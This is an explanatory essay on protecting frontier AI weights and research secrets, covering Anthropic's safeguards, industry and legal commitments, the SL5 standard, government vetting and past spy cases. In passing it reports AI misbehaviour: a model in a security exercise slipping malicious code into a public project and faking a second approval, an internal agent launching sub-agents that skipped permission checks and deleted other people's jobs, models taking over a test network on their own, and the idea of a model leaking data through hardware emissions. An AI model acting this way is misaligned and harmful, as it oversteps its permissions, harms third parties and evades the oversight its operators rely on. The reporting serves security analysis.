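Anthropic is clearer about which attackers its safeguards cover. ASL-3 aims to stop most criminal groups, activist hackers, corporate spies and "unsophisticated" insiders. It excludes state programs that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from unknown software flaws. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders," whom Anthropic defines as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access.

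The exclusion of sophisticated insiders matters most for the comparison with RAND because SL3 is meant to stop even senior researchers with legitimate access, while Anthropic does not aim to stop the employees best placed to copy the weights. Anthropic's own description therefore shows that it does not aim to cover everything SL3 does, which supports Rosen's judgment without relying on anonymous sources.

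Anthropic kept the same exclusions in its second risk report, from August 2026. It wrote that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, could yet defend against such attackers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's analysis on rud.is. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that this is no longer good enough, because ASL-3 now also protects an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data, and the company has no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Such a model is easier to isolate than a public one because its answers never have to reach customers.

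### What Anthropic withholds

In February, Anthropic removed an appendix and part of a note on two-party approval, citing public safety. In August, it listed the same ten controls but blacked out caveats on six of them, without identifying which six. The company has good reason to withhold a list of weaknesses, since an attacker could use it, but readers can't tell whether the limitations are trivial or serious.

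Independent reviewers could read the full text and publish their conclusions without revealing the details. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, had the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not used it, thezvi notes. In February and March, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. The company already knew of weaknesses more severe than any of these, so the result is only partly reassuring.

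Anthropic shows every full-time employee the unredacted version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap. The public version omits details that would reveal too much to attackers about current protections. Wide circulation helps staff hold management to its goals, but it goes against the need-to-know principle, and a single careless or hostile employee could leak the details.

### Whether a cloud provider's staff are insiders

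Anthropic runs its models in Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centers, and Google and Microsoft also build their own AI models. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that this arrangement broke the company's promises. Anthropic's policy at the time listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers it would stop. An executive at a cloud provider could order such a team to open a server, alter the access records and read the weights from memory. Anthropic's protection would therefore be no better than its weakest provider's.

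Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections apply in every cloud environment. Another employee said the scenario was out of scope because a May 2025 update had excluded sophisticated insiders, and people at a cloud provider could count as insiders. Habryka called that an extreme stretch of the word "insider", which most readers take to mean a company's own staff.

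The two sides also disagreed about how many people the exclusion covers. Habryka estimated that it covers 2,000 to 3,000 people on Anthropic's reading, while he and others had assumed 50 to 100. The employee replied that Anthropic's own staff would outnumber outsiders in the group, and he doubted that thousands of people at the partner companies had authorized access to weights. At the 0.1 percent yearly risk per person assumed in earlier examples, the yearly risk is about 10 percent for a group of 100 and about 95 percent for a group of 3,000.

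Habryka gave a 6 percent chance that any of the three providers would attempt such a theft within a year, because discovery would cause an enormous scandal. The argument matters more for attackers who could exploit the same access and don't care about the provider's reputation. A foreign agency might recruit a technician at a provider, who could use a cheap device like the one in the TEE.fail attack. The February 2026 report repeats the definition of a sophisticated insider but doesn't settle whether it can include a provider's employees.

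### Anthropic's security drive in 2026

Anthropic concluded in early April that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses. Its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its staff were using large numbers of autonomous AI agents, and it was adding infrastructure quickly. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company responded by moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, shifting some researchers to security and safeguards, and pausing most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

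The teams reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to weights or customer data. They also made internal services verify each other's identity and set the computing clusters to block unapproved outgoing traffic. Blocking that traffic is a basic precaution, and adding it so late suggests that the ASL-3 protections of May 2025 left gaps that outsiders would not have guessed from the list of controls.

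According to its Roadmap, Anthropic doubted in May 2026 that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, including work on systems with no outside connection, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Engineers used the prototype mostly to measure how much the restrictions would slow people down. They did not build matching physical security, which the company has since made a separate goal.

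Anthropic has also built a prototype of the output checks that Rinberg and colleagues proposed. It runs on the company's real services and tests whether answers came from a particular set of weights. For the project, the company began digitally signing all its internal token traffic, which has already revealed one very rare, harmless error. The prototype is some evidence that output checks can work outside a laboratory, although Anthropic has not published how much hidden data would get past its version.

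Anthropic aims to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by July 1, 2027. Its policy recommends roughly SL4 security for companies whose models can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. Anthropic thinks its own models could plausibly do this as soon as early 2027, so the improvements may come too late.

### What companies and laws promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and SL4 appears only in the industry recommendations. These include SL4 for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological weapons. Anthropic says it cannot commit to SL4 unconditionally, because if one company stopped to improve its security while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. It promises to do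 more if it is confident that its competitors are doing the same. Its Roadmap goals are not binding either, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out, though Anthropic accepts that missing them would reflect poorly on it.

Other developers publish similar policies, usually called safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares them, found that each policy committed the developer to protecting weights from increasingly sophisticated thieves as its models became more dangerous. The versions from 2025 differed widely in how precise that commitment was:

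- Google DeepMind tied its recommendations to RAND's scale. It suggested SL2 for most dangerous abilities, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that automate it.
- OpenAI required layered defenses, restricted access and independent audits for models it rated as high-risk, without naming a RAND level.
- xAI promised security sufficient to stop a motivated thief who did not work for a state.
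- Meta promised to restrict its riskiest models to a small group and to prevent theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable.

Companies revise these documents often, so the wording may have changed. Outsiders could check the most in Google DeepMind's version, because it used RAND's security levels and RAND publishes what each level contains. Meta's qualification about commercial practicability would let it skip almost any security measure that seriously slowed its business.

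Algorithmic secrets get much less attention than weights. Anthropic's policy bases its security thresholds on the theft of weights and has none for methods. xAI's framework referred to "critical model information," which might include a training recipe, but none of the five companies set a target comparable to RAND's ISL scale. Anthropic knows that methods leak, since its August report, according to thezvi, lists the spread of its internal research among the ways the company speeds up AI development elsewhere. Some planned measures would protect methods as a side effect, such as the central records of all important development work that Anthropic wants by January 2027.

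California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights against insiders and outsiders. It sets no minimum level of security, so a company can comply by meeting the standards it sets for itself. As passed in 2025, the law requires a company to report a theft of weights to the state only if the theft leads to death or injury. A company might therefore never have to report that an intelligence agency had copied its model and used it quietly.

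The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. Its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that sign must state which attackers they defend against, including at least insiders and non-state outside attackers. They must also keep a register of every place that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the weights and arrange independent security tests. They must report serious breaches, including the theft of weights, to the authorities within five days. The Code is much more specific than SB 53, but its detailed measures also concern weights and largely omit methods.

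### Why today's protection may not be enough tomorrow

A company that adds defenses can still become more vulnerable to theft. Anthropic gives three reasons in its August report, according to rud.is. New computing capacity keeps coming online at providers whose security varies, which gives thieves more places to try. AI models are improving faster than defenses are. Finally, the company's stricter identity checks and measures against distillation make theft more attractive by closing off easier ways to get a model's abilities.

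Only Anthropic's staff can use Model 2, which gives rivals a motive to steal it. A rival can distill a public model by opening false accounts, but to get Model 2's abilities it would have to steal the weights, break into Anthropic's internal systems or wait for a comparable model. The NSA gave intelligence agencies another motive in early December, when it warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a significant threat to encryption. Those agencies would value a model that can make such discoveries far more than a good chatbot.

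Weaker encryption would also put the weights at risk, because a thief could copy an encrypted file now and keep it until someone finds a way to read it. This threat is serious for diplomatic messages, which can stay sensitive for decades, but less so for weights, because a model several years old would probably be far behind the ones anyone could download by then.

Attacks are also getting cheaper. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The institute tested the two OpenAI models on a simulated company network that its staff had hardened, without deliberately planting a way in. Both models took over the network without human help in every run they completed, and both did original security research to do so. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.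 An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded, and until April no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network.

The conditions favored the attacker. Nobody was defending the network, OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. At a real company, the attacker has to find a way in, and staff can disconnect an intruder. To steal weights, an attacker who has taken over an office network still has to move terabytes of data past an egress limit.

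Rud.is describes a case from July in which the institute gave several models internet access during a security exercise. In ten of 122 runs, a model took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. In the most serious case, the model tried to plant malicious code in a public software project. It hid the code inside a real bug fix, then used a second account it controlled to fake another person's approval. The model had chosen the wrong project, but it used a kind of supply chain attack that RAND considered beyond amateurs. The fake approval also shows how one attacker can get past a weak version of two-party control.

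### What cheap attacks do to RAND's classes

RAND's weakest class of attacker, OC1, has a budget of $1,000, enough for five runs at $168 each. The OC2 budget of $10,000 is enough for 59. If each run against a real, defended network had only a 5 percent chance of success, independent of the others, five runs would have a 23 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and 59 runs about a 95 percent chance. In practice, an alert defender would notice some of the failed runs and fix the vulnerabilities, so the odds would rise more slowly with more runs.

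Money and headcount are becoming poor measures of an attacker's hacking ability. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared a year of real AI-assisted attacks with a standard catalog of hacking techniques. The results challenge the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication, or the number of techniques they use, is a good guide to the risk they pose. In its September threat report, Anthropic says the danger goes beyond finding software flaws, because AI helps attackers work faster and with fewer resources at every stage of an operation.

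Several of the advantages states have are harder to replace with computing power. An amateur with a strong AI model still cannot bribe an engineer, intercept a server during delivery or place an agent on the staff, and has no government protection if the police trace the attack. RAND's attacker classes already include some of these differences, so they may remain useful if assessors give less weight to budgets and more to people, physical access and systems already compromised. Assessors would also have to consider which AI models an attacker can use without restrictions.

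Few attackers now have a model like GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off. But Epoch AI's comparison put open models six to seven months behind on cybersecurity, and anyone can remove an open model's safeguards. If that lag holds, criminals could have a comparable tool by the middle of 2027, giving them hacking skills that RAND had associated with states. A company that started on RAND's 262 controls in August 2026 and took the full year would reach SL3 at about the same time.

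### How AI helps the defenders

A company can run the same attacks on itself first. At $168 a run, one full attempt a day would cost about $61,000 a year, less than one security engineer's salary. A frontier developer also has advantages over a thief because it can use its strongest models before anyone else, give them its source code and network plans, and fix the weaknesses they find. Since developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic has used its models to look for weaknesses in its isolated test environments, and AI reviews changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect.

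Anthropic has tested automated attacks most thoroughly on the filters that block requests about biological weapons, which are a different kind of defense from network security. Its automated system matched or beat the best human attack in all 24 comparisons and took one to two days, compared with weeks or months for people competing for rewards. Networks are more varied than filters, so the result may not fully apply to them, but it suggests that companies can test their defenses far more often than when each test required hiring a team of specialists.

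Once a flaw is found, engineers still have to fix it without breaking a service that millions of people use.

Monitoring has a similar bottleneck. In February, Anthropic's automated supervisor flagged about 10,000 actions by internal AI agents each week. Other software filtered and summarized these, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full records. By August, people were reviewing about 50 a week. The filters cut false alarms roughly 185-fold, but in two tests they also discarded most of the genuine problems, according to thezvi. A company that used AI to watch its employees for signs of theft would also have to trade off missed thefts against false accusations.

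In the April 2026 breach, too, detection took longer than the response. Contractors could access Mythos Preview for about two weeks, but Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

The AI agents a developer uses in its own work can become unmonitored insider threats. In one case from the August report, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company was not logging or monitoring that employee's AI use. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other people's jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this. Staff discovered the agents because the jobs disappeared, so the company might not have noticed if the agents had copied files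 instead.

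## How corporate security compares with military standards and their record

People who find corporate security too weak usually propose government rules instead, because governments were guarding secrets from foreign spies long before AI companies existed. "Military standard" is a loose name for the rules that protect the most sensitive US intelligence. The armed forces, civilian agencies and private defense contractors all follow them.

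### What a military standard consists of

The US government classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much damage its disclosure could do. It restricts some intelligence further, to people approved for a particular compartment. Anyone who wants access needs a security clearance and a work-related reason. Applicants for a clearance fill in a long form, the SF-86, about their relatives, foreign contacts, finances and past. Investigators check the answers against government records and interview people who know the applicant. The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) reports that the government then keeps checking cleared people against criminal, financial and terrorism databases.

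The basic rule for buildings comes from *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), known as ICD 705, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. ICD 705 allows people to process, store, use or discuss compartmented information only inside a SCIF, a room or building that an intelligence agency has accredited in advance. The ban on discussion elsewhere matters most for algorithmic secrets. Under it, the FrontierOrg researcher would have broken the rules by explaining her data recipe at dinner, even though she carried nothing out of the office. An agency head may let other officials accredit buildings and grant exceptions, but the same official may not do both.

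Companion documents specify the construction, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* summarizes the main points. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier with enough soundproofing to prevent eavesdropping. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them. Guards must answer an alarm within 15 minutes if staff lock their papers in approved containers, and within five minutes if papers are left in the open.

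The building also has to contain the faint electromagnetic emissions from computers, screens and cables, because someone outside with a sensitive receiver can sometimes reconstruct data from them. The countermeasures, known by the code name TEMPEST, include metal shielding, filtered power lines and a ban on wireless devices. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, 2025), an article from the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that ODNI tightened these rules in 2025, in the largest change to SCIF standards since 2010. Shielding now has to be part of the walls, ceilings and doors, so many existing SCIFs may need to be completely rebuilt.

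Classified networks have no connection to the internet, and for the most sensitive work two authorized people must be present or approve an action together. People who intentionally mishandle or disclose classified information can go to prison. But ODNI's *ICS 705-1*, the standard that implements ICD 705, requires officials to reach an acceptable level of risk at an acceptable cost rather than eliminate risk entirely.

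Private companies can meet military security standards. Contractors in the National Industrial Security Program follow detailed procedures for handling classified government information, and a contractor that falls short can lose its clearance and the work that depends on it. An AI company doing classified work could join the program too. It is less clear whether a company could protect its own commercial secrets as well without a government agency to clear its staff or approve its buildings.

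### A version for AI companies

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is the most detailed attempt so far. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded in March 2025. The group's technical side has about 100 members, including security engineers from frontier developers. By 2028 or 2029, the group wants companies to be able to put SL5 protection in place within six months of deciding to. The first draft, from March 2026, therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The standard is meant mainly for companies whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves. Such models might be worth more inside the company than as a public service, which would make isolation more practical.

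The design has an outer network that contains smaller areas called weight enclaves. Researchers write code and run experiments on the outer network, which has no connection to the internet but can link several buildings, including city offices. Every link between buildings passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a thief would need to defeat both.

The enclaves hold the protected weights. Each occupies a single building and runs only software the company has tested and digitally signed. Nobody can program interactively inside, so researchers write code outside, send it in for testing, and get results back through a connection whose hardware limits outgoing data.

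The task force has not set that cap, but it is possible to estimate what a strict one would allow. Suppose a company wants the theft of a 2-terabyte weights file to take ten years, even if the thief first compresses it 14-fold. The cap would have to be

2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 14 ÷ 315,000,000 seconds = about 450 bytes per second,

or 39 megabytes a day. At 4 bytes per token, that is about 10 million tokens, as much as 60 people could read in a full working day. But a single AI agent that writes 50 tokens a second produces 4.3 million tokens a day, so the cap would let out the full output of only two agents. With the 11-fold text compression that Rinberg and colleagues achieved, it would let out the output of about 25. A company that wanted thousands of AI researchers would have to follow the draft's other suggestions, such as deleting the models' written reasoning before it leaves the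 enclave, or sending out only a plan that weaker models then carry out.

An enclave's servers stand in shielded racks that weaken escaping signals by 100 decibels, so only one ten-billionth of the power gets out. The racks add a second layer to the building's own shielding. The task force was considering both espionage and the possibility that an advanced model might vary its hardware's emissions to send messages outside.

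Staff fall into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the government form. The company repeats its checks every 18 months for staff at the lowest level and every 13 months for those at the highest.

| Level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Basic checks, a nondisclosure agreement and notice of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | A duty to report foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
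| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with references, and notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Special rules for people who handle weights, intensive monitoring, and restrictions after they leave |

Taken literally, the draft makes most of these levels useless for research. People may use the outer network only inside a secure zone, and only those at SenL-5 may enter one without an escort. A company with 1,000 researchers would have to vet nearly all of them as if they handled weights, or have someone at SenL-5 escort the rest. The task force probably did not intend this, and a later version could fix it by lowering the entry requirement for the outer network. But that would weaken protection for algorithmic secrets, since research code and results are mostly in the outer network, not the enclaves.

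### What the draft leaves open

The task force says it does not know whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5, and that companies may need classified contracts, shared government information or new laws.

Training across several sites is another open problem. The enclaves are not allowed to connect to each other, and anything too large for the cap has to travel between them on encrypted drives. In ordinary training, chips exchange updates every few seconds. The draft's one idea for training across enclaves, which it calls speculative, is to exchange updates once a day by courier. If a training step takes ten seconds, each site would run more than 8,000 steps between exchanges, and the copies of the model might drift too far apart to combine. A company could avoid this by putting all the chips for a training run in one building, but it would have to plan that building years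 ahead.

The enclaves also need AI chips that vendors do not yet make. The chip itself, rather than the main processor, would have to control who can read its memory. It would also have to encrypt its links to other chips, refuse unsigned code and resist physical tampering wherever data is unencrypted. Designers must add these features before they finalize a chip's design, so a company that asks for them after the chip comes out has to wait for a later generation. Even if a chip runs only signed code, an attacker might leak data by running several approved operations in a particular order. In Ascend-CC, a 2024 research prototype, the chip's firmware checks the sequence of operations to prevent this, but it is not yet clear that the method can handle everything researchers do with a model.

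The company's chief security officer certifies its buildings, which is a smaller departure from government practice. ICD 705 gives that decision to an intelligence agency, which, unlike the company, does not lose money when a building opens late. The task force lists self-certification among its open questions, along with how to screen staff from other countries and how much monitoring California and Illinois law would permit.

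### What a company cannot copy

A company can check an applicant's criminal record, employment history and references, but it cannot search intelligence files to learn whether the applicant's business partner works for a foreign spy agency. This is the main weakness of the Private SF-86, because recruited spies usually have clean public records.

Companies also lack classified knowledge of who is attacking them and how. Mitch and colleagues interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025. One industry expert complained that the government shares too much technical detail that companies can find for themselves, and too few of the broad assessments that help executives decide how much to spend. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, proposes giving AI companies classified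 briefings like those that operators of critical infrastructure receive. It adds that companies must also share information with the government, since otherwise hackers who break into a company might learn more about its unreleased models than American officials know.

Government attack teams can imitate foreign agencies more closely than commercial teams can, because they draw on classified intelligence. Their tests also run longer. A team from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency once spent eight months attacking a single federal agency, while commercial tests typically last two or three months. But government teams were short of staff even before cuts in 2025, so AI companies would have to compete with the military for their time.

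The National Security Agency certifies encryption devices to a higher standard than the one in the SL5 draft, but only the government and its contractors can get them.

A company that catches an employee stealing can fire or sue that person, or ask prosecutors to bring a trade-secret case. Linwei Ding's espionage convictions for taking files from Google failed on the question of whether he meant to help the Chinese government. If the files had been classified, prosecutors could have convicted him of removing them without proving that intent.

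Finally, governments can wait for secure facilities more easily than AI companies can. Stolley puts the usual time to accredit a SCIF at 12 to 18 months. If training methods improve threefold a year, a company that stopped work for 18 months would fall behind its rivals by a factor of 3^1.5, or about 5, in efficiency. The company could keep working during the wait, but only in its old offices, where it would be more exposed to spies.

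The government could lend companies some of its powers without taking the companies over. Mitch and colleagues describe three ways it could help them vet staff. It could clear AI staff whose work is in the national interest, even without a federal contract. It could run a background investigation and let the company decide what to do with the result, which would need new legal authority. Or it could check a list of names against its databases and return a pass or fail for each. Chemical plants sent employees' names for this last kind of check, and the program found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. The law behind the program expired in 2023.

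### Clearance rules and foreign staff

US security clearances are for citizens, and many AI researchers are not citizens. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, called the share of non-citizens "extremely high" in a May 2025 talk (Thiergart 2025, in *Security*). She based this on impressions from dealing with the companies, not on a survey. Her only specific figure was an estimate of how many of xAI's technical staff are East Asian, which doesn't measure citizenship.

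A citizens-only rule would disrupt most teams even if only a moderate share of researchers were not citizens. Suppose the share is 40 percent and companies form teams without regard to nationality. The chance that a five-person team has only citizens is 0.6⁵, or 8 percent, so the rule would break up 92 percent of such teams. It would do much less damage if it applied only to the 30 or so people with direct access to the weights, since a company could fill those jobs with citizens. Algorithmic secrets have no such easy solution, because the people who most need to know a method are often the ones who invented it.

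Excluding people can also hand their skills to a rival. In the 1950s the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, over unproven allegations that he was a spy, and he later built missiles for China. An AI researcher who loses access to interesting work could choose to leave for a rival.

Thiergart concludes that AI companies need a new vetting system, open to anyone who wants to work for the American side and can pass its checks. Those checks would be weakest for the applicants who most worry security officials. American investigators can easily talk to an applicant's old neighbors in Ohio but not in Beijing or Tehran, where the government can also threaten the applicant's relatives. Both problems are reasons for caution about some foreign staff and for protections that do not depend on knowing whom to trust, such as two-person approval and caps on outgoing data.

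### What other industries show about enforcement

A strict standard does not improve security if companies only claim to follow it. Mitch and colleagues compared security rules for nuclear plants, chemical plants, the electricity grid, health care, payment cards and government contractors. They repeatedly found that organizations left to assess themselves did not comply.

US health regulators at first relied mainly on self-assessment to enforce the privacy law HIPAA. When they began auditing, they found that many organizations lacked basic protection for electronic records. The Defense Department let contractors certify their own cybersecurity until a 2019 audit found that some did not require multifactor authentication. Many defense contractors now need an independent assessment to win work. Similar gaps could go unnoticed in the SL5 draft's self-certified buildings and under AI laws that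 let developers write their own security frameworks.

Outside inspection has failed too, usually for lack of staff. HIPAA covers more than a million organizations, and at one point the government had 60 investigators, or one for every 17,000 organizations. Approvals for cloud services were so slow that some federal agencies used unapproved ones. Homeland Security went more than ten years without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants. In the payment card industry, some of the automated scanners used to certify merchants missed well-known flaws.

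Frontier AI should be easier to inspect because so few companies develop it. If there were ten, each could have six of the same 60 investigators. It would be difficult to find inspectors who understand AI data centers and to update the rules as fast as attacks change.

Mitch and colleagues set out four options: mandatory federal standards, security conditions for selling AI to the government, certification by an industry group, and voluntary cooperation. They expect mandatory standards to provide the most security and impose the heaviest burden. This is a reasoned judgment, because too little data on actual breaches was public to show which option protects best, and few of their interviewees currently worked at AI companies.

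The electricity industry's experience offers some support for mandatory rules. Its companies wrote voluntary standards after a blackout in 1965, but some did not follow them fully. The industry's standards body asked for legal powers, and Congress granted them in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. AI companies have a similar reason to want rules that bind everyone, because they fear losing ground to careless rivals.

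### Aschenbrenner's case for government control

In Situational Awareness (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that only the government can protect the most advanced AI from a determined foreign state. He wrote that companies lack the power to vet staff intensively and threaten them with prison, and that nobody outside government has the NSA's experience with state attackers. He pointed out that Russian hackers had recently read the email of Microsoft's executives, although Microsoft is far larger and more experienced in security than any AI start-up.

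His list of necessary measures resembles SL5. Data centers would be isolated and guarded like the most secure military bases, and all researchers would work in SCIFs, with clearances, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave their jobs. Running any code would require approval from several people. He wanted the same protection for data centers that run finished models as for those that train them, because both hold the weights.

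The central number in Aschenbrenner's case comes from one unnamed security expert, who estimated that China could probably steal the weights of a human-level AI if that were its top priority, even after an all-out private security effort. The expert also estimated that only something like a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10 percent. Aschenbrenner does not explain how the expert reached these estimates, so they deserve little weight beyond the expert's general experience.

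Aschenbrenner also predicted in June 2024 that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs for human-level AI to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. He named reinforcement learning as one likely source of those breakthroughs. Seven months after his prediction, DeepSeek released R1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning.

A Chinese company got a method of the kind Aschenbrenner had in mind, and sooner than he expected. But R1's timing alone does not show that anything leaked, and there is no public case of anyone passing the method on. His forecast is therefore unconfirmed, though not refuted, since a leak in conversation could easily go unrecorded.

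He was more accurate about weights. He wrote that companies were not on track to protect them from states by the time it mattered, and Anthropic conceded in its August 2026 report that no frontier developer could yet do so.

### How far companies could go alone

Aschenbrenner himself accepts that companies could do much more without help. He thinks copying the practices of secretive hedge funds would protect them much better against ordinary economic espionage. He also estimates that only dozens of people at a company need to know the details of any one breakthrough, even if more need the general idea, and a company can vet and monitor a few dozen people far more closely than a thousand.

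A company can meet most of the SL5 draft's requirements with money and planning, without special legal powers. Any company may disconnect a network, build a windowless room, install a data cap or refuse to run unsigned code. Under an NSA program, the government protects some classified data with layers of commercial products, and the draft's rule about two encryption devices comes from that program. According to MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, the SL5 team is already building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier developers. Anthropic has separately built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security.

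The disagreement is therefore mostly about SL5. Thiergart, whose group is trying to make private SL5 possible, thinks companies can reach SL4 without the government but need its cooperation for SL5. That view fits the evidence better than Aschenbrenner's broader claim. A company can buy or build most of the technical measures, but it can't supply the investigations and criminal penalties that deter or catch recruited insiders, who are also the hardest threat to stop with technology.

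The case for government control depends on governments being good at stopping those insiders. Aschenbrenner concedes that their record is not perfect. Their most famous security failure was in the Manhattan Project, which people most often cite as a model for AI.

### Spies at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had soldiers, fences, censored mail and wartime powers over its staff. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each worker to know only what the job required, and most people at the uranium and plutonium plants did not know what they were making. This compartmentalization was weakest at Los Alamos, the laboratory with the most valuable secrets. Its leaders insisted on freer discussion because designing the bombs required physicists, chemists and explosives experts to solve problems together.

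Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall both worked at Los Alamos, and each gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. Fuchs was a German communist who had fled the Nazis and arrived with a British team, and Groves relied on British assurances about him. Hall was an American who had graduated from Harvard at 18. In 1944, aged 19, he offered his help to a Soviet representative in New York. A citizens-only rule would not have excluded Hall. It would have excluded Fuchs, but also several of the refugee scientists who made the bomb possible.

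Fuchs acted from communist conviction. Hall was also a communist, and said he did not want a country with the bomb to blackmail a Soviet Union without one. Neither man started spying for money, so a search for debts or unexplained wealth would have missed them both. Stricter political screening might have caught them, but many leading scientists of the time had left-wing sympathies, and the project could not spare them all.

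Having two sources made the stolen design much more useful. The Soviet project's leaders feared that American intelligence had planted false information, and they had reason to think they might be shot if the first test failed. Matching descriptions from two separate spies reassured them. If an AI company gives each employee a recipe with different false details, a rival with two recruits can likewise check one version against the other.

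Fewer than one in 1,000 of the project's workers spied for the Soviet Union, but they handed over about 10,000 pages of technical material. The FBI and Army intelligence, which disliked each other, shared the job of catching them. Groves also put much of his effort into hiding the project from Congress and the public. The historian Alex Wellerstein concludes that Groves's security worked against the Axis powers and American politicians, but not against the Soviet Union.

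Identifying a spy did not always lead to punishment. After the war, American codebreakers identified the atomic spies Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall from intercepted Soviet messages. Fuchs confessed and went to prison in Britain. Hall denied everything, and the government never charged him because a trial would have revealed that it could read the messages. An AI company or its government might also choose not to take a thief to court, to protect a source inside a rival.

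### How much time the spies saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* reports estimates that it could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. By those estimates, spying saved the Soviets two or three years and shortened the American monopoly from six or seven years to four.

Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn*, is less sure that the spies saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked and repeated so much of the stolen work that they might have finished about as quickly on their own. But he accepts that the material spared them a lot of uncertainty. Holloway's estimate seems more likely, since checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, but it is a historian's judgment that can't be tested.

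In both accounts, even perfect secrecy could only have delayed the Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union had excellent physicists who had studied nuclear chain reactions before the war, and it would have had the bomb within a few years anyway. The United States also helped by publishing the Smyth Report, an official account of the project, days after Hiroshima. The report left out the bomb's design but showed which methods of producing fissile material were worth trying.

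Situational Awareness cites an earlier episode in which secrecy worked better. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded a reluctant Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could be used in a reactor. A German physicist soon made a faulty measurement and concluded that graphite would not work. With no American result to compare it with, the German project chose heavy water, which was much harder to obtain. Situational Awareness calls this decisive, which is probably too strong, since the German effort was also small and short of resources. The few scientists who knew the secret kept it by agreement, without relying on clearances or guards.

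### Later leaks by cleared insiders

Security rules have become much stricter since Los Alamos, but people with clearances have continued to take secrets out of secure buildings. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered computers for the NSA, gave journalists a large collection of Top Secret documents he had copied from the agency's networks. His administrator's access let him reach far more than he needed for his work. After the leak, the NSA's director announced a two-person rule for administrators, a precaution RAND now recommends to AI companies at SL3.

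Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old who maintained computer networks for the Massachusetts Air National Guard, needed little skill to get around a SCIF's protections. He posted intelligence reports to an online chat group, at first by typing out what he had read and later by taking documents home and photographing them. Supervisors had seen him taking notes on classified material and warned him, but they let him keep his access. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison. Ding had also copied text by hand, and Google accepted his explanation when it first noticed something wrong. In both organizations, someone who could have acted saw the warning signs, so more surveillance would not necessarily have helped.

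Vetting is also difficult because spies are rare, so even a fairly accurate screening test can flag mostly loyal employees. Suppose one in 1,000 of an organization's 10,000 employees is a spy, and a test catches 80 percent of spies but wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else. It will flag eight spies and about 200 loyal employees, and miss two spies. Investigators then have to work out which of the 208 are spies. If the organization dismissed them all instead, it would lose about 25 loyal employees for every spy it removed. A government with trained investigators and access to intelligence files can identify the spies better than a company can, but it still makes mistakes.

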